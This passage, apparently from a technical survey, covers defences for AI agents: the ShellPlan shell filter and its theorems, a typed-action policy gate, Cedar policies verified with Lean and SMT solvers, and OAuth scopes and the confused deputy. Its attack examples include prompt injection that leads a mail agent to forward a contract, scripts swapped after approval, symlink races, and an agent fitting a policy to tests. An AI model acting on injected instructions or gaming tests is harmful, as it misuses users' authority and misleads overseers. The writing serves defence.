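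ShellPlan therefore lists the settings of every repository it finds in the workspace and starts Git only if every setting is on an allowlist. The condition on pipelines protects this check, since a command running at the same time could otherwise change a setting after ShellPlan had read it. ShellPlan also requires every program file to lie outside the workspace. Otherwise an attacker could add a program named `wc` to the project and have it run under the approval meant for the real `wc`.

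### Checking a path when the file opens

When a command contains a redirection such as `> notes.txt`, the shell opens the file and the program writes to its output. ShellPlan removes the shell, so it has to open the file itself. This is easy under a read-only policy, because output may go only to `/dev/null`, a special file that discards everything written to it. If the policy lets the agent write inside the workspace, ShellPlan has to make sure that a path that appears to stay inside the workspace really does.

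A program that checks a path and then opens it can still open the wrong file. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025) describes how an attacker with access to the folder can replace part of the path with a symbolic link (an entry that redirects to another location) after the check. The program then opens the path it approved and follows the link somewhere else. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. It resembles the problem with the two parsers, except that here the text stays the same and the disk changes between the check and the opening.

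The remedy is to make the check part of opening the file. The Linux manual's *openat2(2)* documents a system call that can refuse any path leading out of a given directory. An older option, `O_NOFOLLOW`, refuses symbolic links only in the last component of a path, so the system still follows links earlier in the path. ShellPlan uses the older option but applies it to one component at a time. It starts at the top of the workspace, opens each directory relative to the previous one, and confirms that each is the one it authorized.

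At the end of the path, ShellPlan opens the file without emptying it, then rejects it if it isn't a regular file or if it has more than one name. Linux lets a single file have several names in different folders (hard links), so a file inside the workspace may also have a name outside it. ShellPlan empties the file and lets the program write to it only after it passes both checks.

Li states the result as a proposition. For every redirection target t that ShellPlan opens,

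t = `/dev/null` or t ∈ W,

where W is the workspace, and for output under a read-only policy only t = `/dev/null` is possible. If the policy permits writing in the workspace, then at the moment of opening the path still leads to the authorized location, no component is a symbolic link, the target lies outside the directories that ShellPlan recognizes as Git's, and the file is regular and has only one name.

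The proposition covers changes to the disk by other specified commands in the same plan, but not by unrelated processes. For those, Li has only test results. In 1,000 rounds, a second process kept swapping a directory for a link to a place outside the workspace while ShellPlan tried to write there. No write landed outside the workspace. ShellPlan wrote inside it 83 times, and in 741 rounds it crashed with an unhandled error because a directory had disappeared during the check. Li's audits also found one form of Git directory that ShellPlan failed to recognize.

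### The two theorems

Both theorems concern a formal model of ShellPlan, and Li states two assumptions.

A1, the trusted base, covers everything outside the workspace: the installed programs, the system and user configuration, and the environment variables the agent inherits. The attacker controls only the files in the workspace and the text the agent reads.

Assumption A2 is that when ShellPlan starts a specified utility b with arguments in Σ_b, b reads its options as Σ_b describes, writes only to its output streams, and starts no other program unless the trusted configuration causes it to. The exceptions are that `sort` may create temporary files and two Git subcommands may refresh an index file that Git keeps for its own use.

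The single-interpretation theorem establishes that ShellPlan runs only what it checked. Let H be a small fixed set of read-only probes, such as the commands that list Git's settings. If ShellPlan cannot compile s, or the policy does not authorize the plan, then ShellPlan runs nothing except probes and opens none of the files that s names as redirection targets. If Π ⊢ P ok, then, in slightly simplified notation,

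Started(P) ⊆ Checked(P) ∪ H.

Started(P) is the set of processes that ShellPlan itself starts, and Checked(P) is the set of simple commands in the plan that passed the checks after expansion. ShellPlan never passes any part of s to a shell. This theorem does not depend on A2, because it does not cover what a program does after it starts.

Li sketches a proof by strong induction on the height of the plan, meaning the number of levels in its tree. The base case is a single command without substitutions. The claim holds in this case because ShellPlan starts commands at only one point in its code, after the checks and without a shell.

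Suppose the claim holds for every plan lower than P. If P joins two plans with `&&`, ShellPlan runs the first and perhaps the second. Both are lower than P, so every process comes from a checked command in one of them. If P is a simple command with a substitution in one of its arguments, ShellPlan runs the nested plan first. That plan is also lower than P, and the authorization of P already covered every command in it. ShellPlan then inserts the nested plan's output into the argument as text, which it never parses as a command, and starts the outer program as in the lowest case. The proof needs strong induction because a nested plan may be several levels below the plan that contains it.

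The containment theorem extends the result to effects. It requires A1, A2, an authorized plan and a specification for every program in the plan. Then

Processes(P) ⊆ Commands(P) ∪ H ∪ T
Writes(P) ⊆ Redirections(P) ∪ Temp ∪ Index

Processes(P) now includes programs started by other programs, and Temp and Index are the files that A2 makes exceptions for. T contains helpers that the trusted configuration starts, and Writes(P) excludes what they write. By the first theorem, every process that ShellPlan starts is a probe or a command with checked arguments. A2 limits what each of these processes can start and write, and the proposition limits the redirections.

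The theorem shows that the plan that counts the lines of the README and searches it writes no files, because it contains no `sort`, Git command or redirection. For plans that use Git, the theorem guarantees slightly less than the read-only policy requires. When Li ran ShellPlan on commands from recorded agent sessions, 5 of the 348 it admitted refreshed Git's index, which the policy, taken literally, prohibits. None of the other 343 broke the policy.

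### What Li tested instead of proving

Li has published only sketches of the proofs. The full versions, which will link the steps of the argument to lines of the program, are due after a 90-day disclosure period that began on November 22, 2026. Anderson's second demonstration, that the working system corresponds to the model, therefore still rests mainly on tests. A2, a claim about other people's software, also rests mainly on tests.

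Agreement with Bash is also tested rather than proved. Neither theorem claims that the plan P matches how Bash would have interpreted the string s. Security doesn't require this, because even if ShellPlan misreads a command, it runs the same version it checked. A parser differential between ShellPlan and Bash can therefore produce a wrong answer but not bypass the policy. Wrong answers still matter because an agent may act on them.

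Proving that a filter interprets commands as Bash does would require a formal model of Bash, and Smoosh models only the POSIX standard. Greenberg and Blatt found bugs in Bash and several other shells while building Smoosh, so proving that the filter follows the standard would not establish that it agrees with the Bash on a developer's computer.

Li's tested property applies to admitted commands whose result does not depend on chance or timing. Either the exit status and both output streams match those of Bash, or ShellPlan stops with a reason after printing a correct beginning. On commands from recorded attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs, all 343 comparisons matched byte for byte. A second collection, NL2Bash, pairs shell commands with English descriptions. ShellPlan admitted 434 of its 1,523 commands. Of these, 407 matched exactly and one exposed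 a real misreading, while the remainder involved refusals, unpredictable output, size limits and similar causes. The misreading concerns substitutions inside a pipeline. Given

`echo "hello world" | echo test=$(cat)`

Bash prints `test=hello world`, while ShellPlan prints only `test=` because it does not connect `cat` to the pipe. The command changes no files and runs no unapproved program, so both theorems hold for it even though ShellPlan's output is wrong.

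### What ShellPlan refuses

On Li's collection of 161 read-only commands, ShellPlan escalated 12, or 7.45%, and it allowed none of the 316 commands that were not read-only. The next-strictest production filters, those of Mistral Vibe and Codex, escalated 28 and 37 of the 161, and each allowed two commands that were not read-only. So a filter built to support proofs does not have to escalate more safe commands than one that isn't. ShellPlan's checks took a median of 1.28 milliseconds per task, compared with about six seconds for a language model acting as judge.

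The overall drop in completions, from 93 of 100 harmless runs without a filter to 74 with ShellPlan, overstates the filter's effect on ordinary work. In 40 of those runs, the prompt deliberately asked for shell features that ShellPlan does not support, to test whether the agent could recover. Completions in that group fell from 40 to 25. In the 60 runs of standard development tasks, they fell from 53 to 49. Six frontier models completed all 36 of their standard runs with and without ShellPlan, so the four lost completions all came from smaller models.

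ShellPlan escalated at least one command for approval in 54 harmless runs, but nobody was present to give it. The agents still finished the task in 36 of those runs, mostly by rewriting the command.

ShellPlan did less well on recorded sessions. Li replayed the commands from 60 of them and counted how many of the read-only steps ShellPlan would have admitted. It would have admitted 343 of 456 in the SWE-bench Verified sessions, and none of 108 in 12 sessions recorded with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent.

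OpenHands scored zero because of one missing feature. It began all 108 commands by changing to the project folder with `cd`, which ShellPlan does not support because `cd` changes which files later paths refer to and the compiler does not track the current folder. Across all 60 sessions, `cd` and `nl`, a line-numbering program missing from the policy, accounted for 198 of 221 escalations.

Li proposes to add a specification for `nl` and to track the current folder. The specification is routine work, but tracking the folder would make the meaning of one command depend on the command before it, and the proofs would have to cover that. A live agent might also learn to leave out the `cd`, which a replay cannot show. For now, a developer who used ShellPlan to check OpenHands' commands would have to approve nearly all of them by hand.

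### Test runners and build tools

The containment theorem does not cover running tests and building software, which take up much of a coding agent's time. A developer can permit `pytest`, which runs the tests of a Python project, or `make`, which follows build instructions stored in the project. ShellPlan then starts the program with exactly the arguments it checked, and the single-interpretation theorem still holds. But the program then runs code from the workspace, which is the part of the computer that the attacker controls under A1.

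A better specification would not help with programs like `npm test`, because it would have to be true of every test anyone might put in the project. Li therefore leaves such programs without specifications, and ShellPlan marks any plan that contains one of these programs as outside the theorem.

Admitted commands can violate the policy even without an attacker. Li added `pytest` and the comparison program `diff` to the read-only policy and replayed the SWE-bench Verified sessions. Apart from the index refreshes, 44 of the 398 admitted commands had effects that the policy prohibits, and all 44 were test runs. A sandbox has to set the limits for these programs. ShellPlan never changes the sandbox settings, so a developer can run it inside a sandbox without its approvals weakening those limits.

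### Judging typed actions instead of strings

ShellPlan accepts the shell strings that coding agents already write. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) studies a gate that makes its decision without shell strings. The gate receives a typed action, which is a record with separate fields for the verb (such as "delete"), the operands, the files the operands resolve to, any variables set for the command, and, if the command names the program by its path, a digest that identifies the program's exact contents.

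Jing divides the file system into zones, including a working area and a protected area, and the gate bases its decision on the zone that actually contains the target. It resolves symbolic links first, so a request to delete a file in the working area gets a different decision if the file name is a link to a protected file. It can also detect when an action touches more objects than the agent declared, and it can identify a renamed copy of a program by its contents.

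An agent can submit the record directly as a "structured intent", with an operation from a fixed list and absolute paths, so no component has to parse shell syntax to reach a verdict. If the agent submits a string instead, a parser that Jing calls the realiser converts it into a record, with the usual risks of parsing. A bug made the realiser pass on an empty list of arguments when it failed to parse a broken command, so the gate received no target and had nothing to deny. Jing fixed the bug. The realiser does not interpret pipelines and substitutions, which the gate then refuses or escalates.

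Jing also ties each approval to what will run, using a single-use credential that names the verb, the files, the full arguments and a digest of the contents. An earlier paper on the same design, *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), explains that the first version recorded only the description of the action, so an agent could obtain approval for a harmless script and replace it before it ran. The executor now checks the bytes against the approval immediately before execution. This run-time check serves the same purpose as ShellPlan's first theorem, but the evidence that it works comes from tests.

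The gate decided all 61 cases in a fixed test table correctly. Jing then introduced 50 deliberate faults into the gate, one at a time, and the tests detected 46. In another experiment, 25 of 65 test scripts caused prohibited effects without the gate and none did with it, and all eight harmless scripts ran. But the executor in that experiment blocked only scripts that the gate denied, and ran those marked "ask". When the executor also blocked scripts marked "ask", none of the eight harmless scripts ran, because the gate had marked comment lines and boilerplate "ask". Removing the boilerplate before the gate checked the scripts solved the problem. Jing wrote the rules, the test cases and the deliberate faults, and warns that they may all overlook the same problems.

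The gate and a sandbox catch different things. When Jing wrote the gate's policy as a profile for AppArmor, a Linux security system that limits which files a program may use, 8 of the 25 prohibited effects still occurred. A profile that grants write access to a folder cannot also stop a program from destroying the folder. In the earlier paper's Windows tests, 30.8% of attacks succeeded against the gate and its credentials alone, and 7.7% succeeded once Jing added a sandbox.

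Jing offers no theorem, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) has one for a similar gate: no model output can cause an action that the gate denies. The theorem assumes that the gate is implemented correctly and that every action passes through it.

Jing acknowledges limits to what the gate can determine. The gate judges each statement in a sequence separately, so it ignores variables set in one statement when it judges the next. ShellPlan avoids this problem by escalating `cd` and permitting only a few harmless variables. The gate also cannot resolve a program name without a path, because the operating system does that later. Recognizing a program by its contents helps only if somebody maintains a list of known programs.

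The gate also models only the file system. A network request has no file as its target, so the gate cannot check where the data goes. By default, it sends any action without a file target to a person for review. When Jing relaxed this rule for commands that only print text, the gate allowed a recursive deletion because the realiser had failed to find the deletion's target. The stricter rule had been preventing harm from parser mistakes, and Jing had to add a separate guard against them. ShellPlan's containment theorem has a similar gap, since it limits the processes a plan starts and the files it writes, but not the files its programs read.

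## Deny-by-default policies that can be analysed by proof

Jing's gate checks a record with named fields instead of a shell string. Many ordinary applications, such as payroll and document-sharing software, similarly decide who may do what by sending a structured request to a policy engine, which compares it with written rules and returns allow or deny.

Cedar is an open-source language for writing permission rules separately from an application's code. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) designed it at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and kept it small enough that a program can prove properties of the rules. *Cedar* gives three reasons for separating the rules. When they are written into the application, programmers easily get nested conditions wrong, an auditor has to read the whole program to find them, and changing one permission means releasing a new version of the software.

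### From request to decision

According to Cedar's documentation, a request has four parts: the principal (who is asking), the action, the resource it acts on, and the context (a record of further facts). For an agent's tool call, the action can be the tool and the context can hold the arguments the model chose. The engine also receives data about users and resources, such as the groups they belong to.

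AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example for a tool that pays refunds. Only the user John may process refunds, and only of $500 or less. With its names shortened, the rule reads:

```
permit (
  principal is OAuthUser,
  action == Action::"process_refund",
  resource == Gateway::"refunds"
) when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "John" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
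};
```

A policy usually contains several such rules, and each begins with either `permit` or `forbid`. For a policy C, a request ρ and data σ about users and resources, the decision is

authorize(C, ρ, σ) = allow if at least one permit rule in C applies and no forbid rule in C applies, and deny otherwise.

Cedar allows John's request for a $200 refund because the permit rule applies, and denies the same request from Mary because no rule applies. If the policy also forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old, John's request for a $200 refund on such an order matches both rules, and Cedar denies it. Cedar has no "ask" verdict, so developers who want to escalate a call have to add that step to the application.

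Permit rules have an effect only if the system denies requests by default. *Brain API* (2026) describes an agent control system whose internal model allowed any request that no rule prohibited. When the system's developers tried to express Cedar's example policies in that model, the permit rules had no effect, and the system would have admitted every request that the forbid rules did not cover.

If a rule fails to evaluate, for instance because it reads a field missing from the request, Cedar skips it. Skipping a permit rule can only lead to more denials, but skipping a forbid rule can allow a request that the rule was meant to block, so Cedar does not fail closed in that case. The designers considered denying every request that produced an error, but then adding one faulty rule could shut down a working application. Cedar reports errors along with its decision, so an application can refuse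 any request that produced one.

### What Cedar's developers proved in Lean

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks each step of them. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe a model of Cedar in Lean and the properties they proved about it:

- If no permit rule applies, the decision is deny. An empty policy therefore denies everything. It follows that behind every allowed request there is a permit rule that somebody wrote, which the developers state as a separate theorem.
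- If any forbid rule applies, the decision is deny, however many permit rules also apply. A company can write "no refunds after 90 days" once, and no permit rule that anyone adds later can override it.
- The order of the rules makes no difference, and neither do duplicates. Nobody can change a decision by moving a rule up or down the file.
- For speed, the engine evaluates only the rules that could concern a given request. This selection never changes the decision.
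- The validator is sound. This is a tool that checks rules before anyone uses them, against a schema, which lists the types of users and resources, the actions, and the fields each of them has. If the validator accepts a rule, evaluating it never causes a type error, such as reading a field that doesn't exist or comparing a name with a number, provided that the request and the data fit the schema.
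- Cedar's functions always finish.

The validator's soundness matters most for forbid rules, because a misspelled field name would otherwise make Cedar skip the rule. The theorem does not rule out errors caused by arithmetic overflow or by the application failing to supply data about a user whom a rule mentions.

It was also by far the hardest property to prove. The proofs about the validator take 4,686 lines, while those about decisions take 347 because the decision procedure itself is only a few lines long. Attempting the validator proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, including one that could make it run forever, which random testing had missed.

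All of these theorems are about the Lean model. Applications run a separate Rust program, which is roughly ten times as long and includes a parser that the model lacks. The developers test the two against each other on millions of random inputs, which has exposed further bugs. According to Lean's website, AWS releases a new version of Cedar only if the model, proofs and tests are up to date.

Lean's kernel is part of the trusted base, but other programs can check the same proofs. Lean's *Test "cedar"* page compares 36 proof checkers, and 23 of them, including the official one, accept Cedar's proofs.

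### Asking a solver about every request

The Lean theorems do not show that a policy is correct, so Cedar will enforce a refund limit even if the limit is wrong. To check a particular policy, Cedar's developers translate it into a logical formula and give the formula to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. The solver either finds values, such as numbers, text, sets and truth values, that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

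Let Allowed(C) be the set of all requests, with their accompanying data, that policy C allows. *AutoCedar* (2026), which describes a system that writes policies with a language model and checks them with a solver, relies on the fact that many requirements can themselves take the form of Cedar policies. If R is such a requirement, then "C never allows more than R" means

Allowed(C) ⊆ Allowed(R).

To prove that R allows every request that C allows, the analysis uses a solver to search for a request that C allows and R does not. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the statement is true of every request. If it finds one, that request is a counterexample. Two policies are equivalent if each allows everything the other does.

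AWS's refund rule can serve as an example, because it does not quite match its description. The description permits refunds "of $500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts below 500. Let R be the same rule with `<=` in place of `<`. Let j stand for "the user is John" and a for the amount, which is a whole number. Leaving out the parts that C and R share, they allow a request under these conditions:

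- C: j ∧ a < 500
- R: j ∧ a ≤ 500

(The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".) The solver looks for values that make one condition true and the other false:

(j ∧ a < 500) ≠ (j ∧ a ≤ 500)

The only solution is j = true and a = 500. The policy denies John's request for a refund of exactly $500, although the requirement allows it.

Suppose a developer tries to fix this by adding a second rule for refunds of exactly $500, but forgets to repeat the condition about John. The policy now allows a request if

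(j ∧ a < 500) ∨ a = 500.

The developer runs the comparison again, and the solver returns a different counterexample, in which j is false and a = 500. The original mistake only blocked a legitimate refund, but this one lets any logged-in user pay out $500.

The developer deletes the second rule and changes `<` to `<=` in the first. The two conditions are now identical, so the solver proves that no request satisfies one but not the other. It would prove the same for `< 501`, because no whole number lies between 500 and 501. The proof covers every user name and every amount that Cedar's 64-bit integers can represent.

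Those amounts include negative ones. Since −200 is less than 500, both the policy and the requirement allow John a refund of −$200, so the solver finds no discrepancy. A person has to notice that the requirement is incomplete and add a lower limit.

A developer who has no written requirement to check a new policy against can compare it with the old one. In AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a rule gives a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless they include limited-edition products. An edit then narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The analysis shows that the new policy is more permissive, even though the added condition makes it look stricter, because an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount.

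### The same policy under unit tests

A unit test submits one request and compares the decision with the expected one. A developer might write three tests for the refund rule: John may refund $100, John may not refund $600, and Mary may not refund $100. The original policy, the version that lets anyone refund $500, and the final version all pass these tests.

An experienced tester would add a test at the limit. A $500 refund by John exposes the first mistake, but a test for the second needs a $500 refund by somebody else. A careful person can cover every combination of two conditions, but each further rule multiplies the number of combinations. Tests are weaker still if a language model writes the policy and can read the tests. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) warns that an agent may fit a policy to the existing tests so that it passes them but fails on other inputs.

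Tests that expect a denial also prove little about a deny-by-default engine. Two of the three refund tests expect a denial, and an empty policy would pass both. *Brain API* reports agreement on allowed requests separately because most of the requests in its comparison with Cedar were denied, and any deny-by-default system would easily match those denials.

The solver cannot fully replace unit tests, because a test can exercise the whole running system, from the login to the payment tool, while the solver analyses only the policy.

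### What Cedar leaves out

If developers wrote policies in a general-purpose language such as Python, no algorithm could always answer these questions correctly, by Rice's theorem. Cedar's designers therefore restricted the language. A rule cannot use general loops, store anything, read a file or contact another computer, and it can multiply a number only by a constant.

In exchange, the analysis is sound, meaning that if it reports that a requirement holds, the requirement holds for every request. It is also complete, so every violation it reports is real. The questions are decidable, so the solver can in principle settle all of them.

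Group membership nearly prevented Cedar policies from being analysed by proof. In Cedar, a team can belong to another team but never to itself, even indirectly. A rule that applies only if team A belongs to team B and B belongs to A can therefore never be satisfied by valid data. But unless the formula excludes circular membership, the solver will return a false counterexample in which each team contains the other. Adding "for every team t, t does not belong to itself" would exclude it, but statements about every team make the question undecidable, so the solver may time out.

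Cutler and colleagues avoid such statements by observing that a rule can refer to only a finite number of users, teams and resources. The formula needs the constraints only for those. Let anc(t) be the set of teams to which t belongs, directly or indirectly. For the rule about A and B, the constraints include:

- A ∉ anc(A)
- if B ∈ anc(A), then anc(B) ⊆ anc(A)

If A belongs to B, the second constraint puts every team in anc(B) into anc(A) as well. If B also belongs to A, then A is in anc(B) and therefore in anc(A), which the first constraint prohibits. The solver's result that the rule can never apply is therefore correct.

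The restrictions exclude some useful policies. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) points out that Cedar keeps no memory between requests, which limits the rules it can express about the order of an agent's actions. A limit of $500 per refund is easy to write, but a limit of $500 per day works only if the application keeps the running total and includes it in each request.

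The rule language in *Brain API* is even smaller than Cedar. It can only compare a field with a fixed value, and it could express less than a quarter of the policy logic in Cedar's examples, much of which concerns relations such as ownership.

### Verifying the analysis

The analysis is also software, and a mistake in the translation could make it report a proof of something false. In 2024, Cutler and colleagues proved the translation correct on paper for part of Cedar. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, wrote the whole analysis except the solver in Lean, and proved in Lean that it is correct for all of Cedar.

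Torlak's main example is a policy that lets users of a learning website take introductory computer science courses. The analysis checks whether this policy denies every request. SymCert translates the policy into a formula, adds the constraints on group membership, and passes both to the solver. The solver finds a solution, and SymCert turns it into a counterexample in which Alice asks to take a course named "Lean 101".

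The last step is hard because a solver's solution assigns groups to every course and category that could exist, which is infinitely many, while real data is finite. The solution can also break Cedar's rules wherever the formula had no constraints. In Torlak's example, the solver made a category called "All" a member of itself. SymCert removes all group memberships from items that the policy cannot reach, which does not affect the decision. It then keeps only the finite set of items that the counterexample needs.

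To prove the translation correct, Torlak split the claim into two simpler ones. Let E be a description of a request in which some values are unknown, and let I be the solver's choice of values for them. For an expression e in a policy,

I(compile(e, E)) = compile(e, I(E)) = eval(e, I(E)).

By the first equality, the result is the same whether the unknowns get their values before or after the translation. By the second, once nothing is unknown, the translation gives the same answer as Cedar itself. Together they imply that any values the solver finds that make the formula true are values for which the expression evaluates to true in Cedar. With the two halves proved, the Lean proof of the combined theorem is four lines long.

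The theorems about the example analysis have a simple form. Let V(C) be its result for a policy C:

- if V(C) = "proved", then C denies every well-formed request
- if V(C) is a counterexample, then it is a well-formed request that C allows

Both theorems assume that the solver is correct, so the solver remains in the trusted base. "Well-formed" means the data contains every user and resource that the policy or the request mentions, and group membership has no cycles. Torlak notes that without this condition, missing data could cause nearly every interesting property to fail.

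The proofs took 505 hours, compared with 158 for the code they cover, but they made later work much quicker. Torlak wrote and verified five analyses in one working day. Two test whether a policy denies everything or allows everything. The other three test whether two policies are equivalent, whether they have no allowed request in common, and whether one allows everything the other does. A prototype built on these analyses found redundant or ineffective rules in three of eight example applications.

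AWS runs a Rust version of the analyses in production and tests it every day against the Lean version. The theorems are about the Lean version, so confidence that they hold for the production service depends on those tests, as it does with Cedar itself. An older AWS tool, Zelkova, processes a billion queries a day about permissions in Amazon's cloud. Its translation is sound but not complete, so evidently an analysis can be useful even if some of its alarms are false.

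### Cedar in front of an agent's tools

In March 2026 AWS made Cedar policies generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The agent's tool calls pass through a gateway outside the agent's code. Once a developer attaches a policy engine, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits.

When a developer adds a rule, AgentCore always checks it against a schema generated from the tool descriptions. A setting determines whether the solver also runs. According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, in `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS` mode the solver analyzes the new rule together with all existing ones, and AgentCore rejects the new rule if the result is overly permissive, overly restrictive or ineffective. `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS` mode skips this analysis.

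AWS gives two examples of policy mistakes the solver finds. In the first, a rule applies only to customers whose tier is both Gold and Platinum, so it never applies. Its author meant "or". In the second, a permit rule covers refunds below $100 for Gold customers, but a forbid rule blocks all refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers, so the permit rule has no effect.

These checks look for patterns that would be suspicious in any policy. They would probably not catch the wrong limit in the refund rule, because the same rule would be sensible for a company that wants refunds to stay below $500. Finding that mistake requires comparing the policy with a statement of what the company wants, such as R. *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a separate open-source tool from AWS that makes this comparison.

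The second check happens at each tool call. The gateway builds a request that takes the user's name or customer tier from a login token, which the model cannot alter, and the refund amount from the model's arguments. A prompt injection can therefore change the amount but not the name or tier, and the rule limits the amount. Disselkoen and colleagues measured a median of 10 microseconds for a decision by Cedar's production code, so the evaluation hardly slows an agent down.

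The gateway also omits from the agent's tool list any tool that the current rules would deny regardless of its arguments. For trials, AWS provides a `LOG_ONLY` mode, in which the engine records its decisions but does not enforce them, so even a policy with a complete proof blocks nothing.

### Google's verifier for CEL

Google published a similar tool in August 2026 for the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for writing conditions. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines, uses CEL in rules about what may run. Google's documentation describes CEL as non-Turing-complete, meaning it cannot, by design, express every possible computation.

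The verifier uses Z3, another SMT solver. It can test whether two expressions are equivalent, whether an expression is always true, and whether a policy's result satisfies an assertion under stated assumptions. In one of Google's examples, a rule accepts ports 80 and 443, but only in production:

`(is_prod && port == 80) || (is_prod && port == 443)`

An agent shortens it to:

`is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443`

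CEL applies `&&` before `||`, so the shorter rule accepts port 443 everywhere. The verifier reports a violation with the counterexample `is_prod = false` and port 443. Adding parentheses around the two port conditions restores the original meaning, and the verifier then reports that the rules are equivalent.

Cedar's designers designed the language to be analysed, whereas Google had to build its verifier for a language in which applications can define their own functions. If a possible violation depends on a function that has no translation for the solver, the verifier returns "Inconclusive". Google chose this so that the verifier would report only real violations and false alarms would not hold up a software release. A team that wants the check to fail closed therefore has to treat "Inconclusive" as a failure.

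The second bound is on nested data, such as lists of lists. The verifier examines these structures only to a depth that the developer sets, which keeps the solver from running forever. The check proves nothing about data nested more deeply than that.

### Requests and effects

A proof about a policy covers the requests that the schema describes, as the engine receives them. In the refund example, the solver proved that Cedar allows a call only if the field `amount` contains 500 or less. If the tool behind the gateway treats that number as euros, or pays twice after a network failure, the company loses money even though the proof is correct.

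According to Cedar's security guide, the application is responsible for establishing who the user is, converting input to a standard form, protecting the data that decisions depend on, and supplying a schema that matches reality.

A Cedar policy can permit a file-reading tool to open any path that begins with the name of the project folder. But Cedar only compares text and has no access to the disk, so a symbolic link can still lead the tool outside the project. The tool therefore needs its own check when it opens a file, like the one ShellPlan makes for output.

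The gateway also controls only the calls that pass through it. An agent with a shell and its own credential for the payment service can contact that service directly, and then only the credential and the service limit its refunds.

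## Scopes and capabilities: limiting the authority an agent holds

An agent usually accesses a payment or mail service with an access token, a string that its program sends with each request. Many online services issue tokens under a standard called OAuth, which lets a user authorize a program without giving it a password. The user logs in at an authorization server, sees which permissions the program requests and approves them. The server then issues a token with those permissions, which OAuth calls scopes.

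### How an agent collects scopes

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. MCP's current rules for tokens, in *Authorization* (2026), build on OAuth. Suppose an agent without a token asks a file server for a document. The server rejects the request and names the required scope, `files:read`. The agent's program sends the user to the authorization server, obtains a token with that scope and repeats the request. When the agent later tries to save a change, the server rejects the request because the token lacks the required scope, which it names as `files:write`.

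The program now asks for a new token, a procedure that MCP calls step-up authorization. If S is the set of scopes the program has requested so far and R is the set the server has just named, the program requests

S ∪ R.

If it requested only R, the new token could write files but might no longer read them. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, points out that an agent's task may run for a long time and need more privileges as new information arrives. But these steps can only add to S, so an agent that needed `files:write` for one document in the morning may still have it in the afternoon, when it reads a document that an attacker wrote.

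MCP is stricter about where a token works. Each token is for one server, which must not accept or pass on any other token. A file server, for example, must reject a token meant for the user's mail. However, authorization is optional in MCP, and these rules cover only servers the agent reaches over HTTP. A server that exchanges text directly with a program on the same computer takes its credentials from its environment instead.

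### What a mail scope leaves open

Suppose a user asks an agent to send the minutes of a meeting to a colleague, Ada. The agent's token has the scope `mail:send`. For a request q, the mail service checks whether

operation(q) ∈ scopes(token).

This condition does not restrict the recipient, the content or the number of messages, and a prompt injection could change all three. The agent could send the user's tax return to a stranger instead of the minutes to Ada, and it could keep sending messages until the token expires or some other limit stops it. A read-only scope would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from sending the minutes.

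OAuth allows finer scopes than these. A scope is a string whose meaning the service defines, and MCP lets a server determine the required scopes from a request's arguments. A mail service could define a scope for emailing only Ada, but the user would have to approve a new scope for every recipient.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub. An agent with one common kind of token can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can reach. To summarize the open issues of one repository, it needs two read-only tools. GitHub also offers tokens restricted to a single repository, but the user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

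### The confused deputy

Broad authority is most dangerous in a program that takes instructions from someone else. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler that recorded statistics about its use in a file called STAT, in a system directory. Tymshare's staff gave the compiler the right to write any file in that directory so that it could write STAT. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.

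The company's billing records, BILL, were in the same directory as STAT. A customer gave BILL as the name of the output file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

Let U be the set of files the customer may write, and H the set the compiler may write in its own right. The operating system let the compiler open a file f if

f ∈ U ∪ H.

For debugging output, the correct test was f ∈ U. BILL was in H but not in U, so it passed the first test but would have failed this one. The operating system could not apply the correct test because the compiler's request contained only a file name and did not identify which right the compiler was using. Authority that a program uses without identifying it in the request is called ambient authority, and Hardy calls a program in the compiler's position a confused deputy.

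The obvious fixes did not work well. The compiler could have refused every file in the system directory, but some customers might have had legitimate access to that directory. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two.

With capabilities, the compiler would hold a reference to STAT that lets it write that file but gives it no rights to anything else in the directory. The customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer without a capability for BILL could not pass one, so the compiler would not need to examine file names.

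An agent that handles mail with its user's rights is in the compiler's position. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the inbox, and one message contains an instruction to forward a contract to an outside address. The sender has no right to read or forward the user's mail. The agent has both rights, so if it follows the instruction, the mail service accepts the request. As at Tymshare, an outsider has chosen the target and somebody else's authority has done the rest. (In the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, the term has a narrower meaning. It refers there to intermediary servers that attackers exploit to obtain authorization without the user's proper consent.)

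This solution only partly carries over to language models. The compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. A language model does not separate its user's request from the attacker's message in this way. If it holds one capability for writing to Ada and another for writing to anybody, injected text can lead it to use the second. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) therefore concludes that software outside the agent must decide which credentials the agent gets.

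### Three misunderstandings about capabilities

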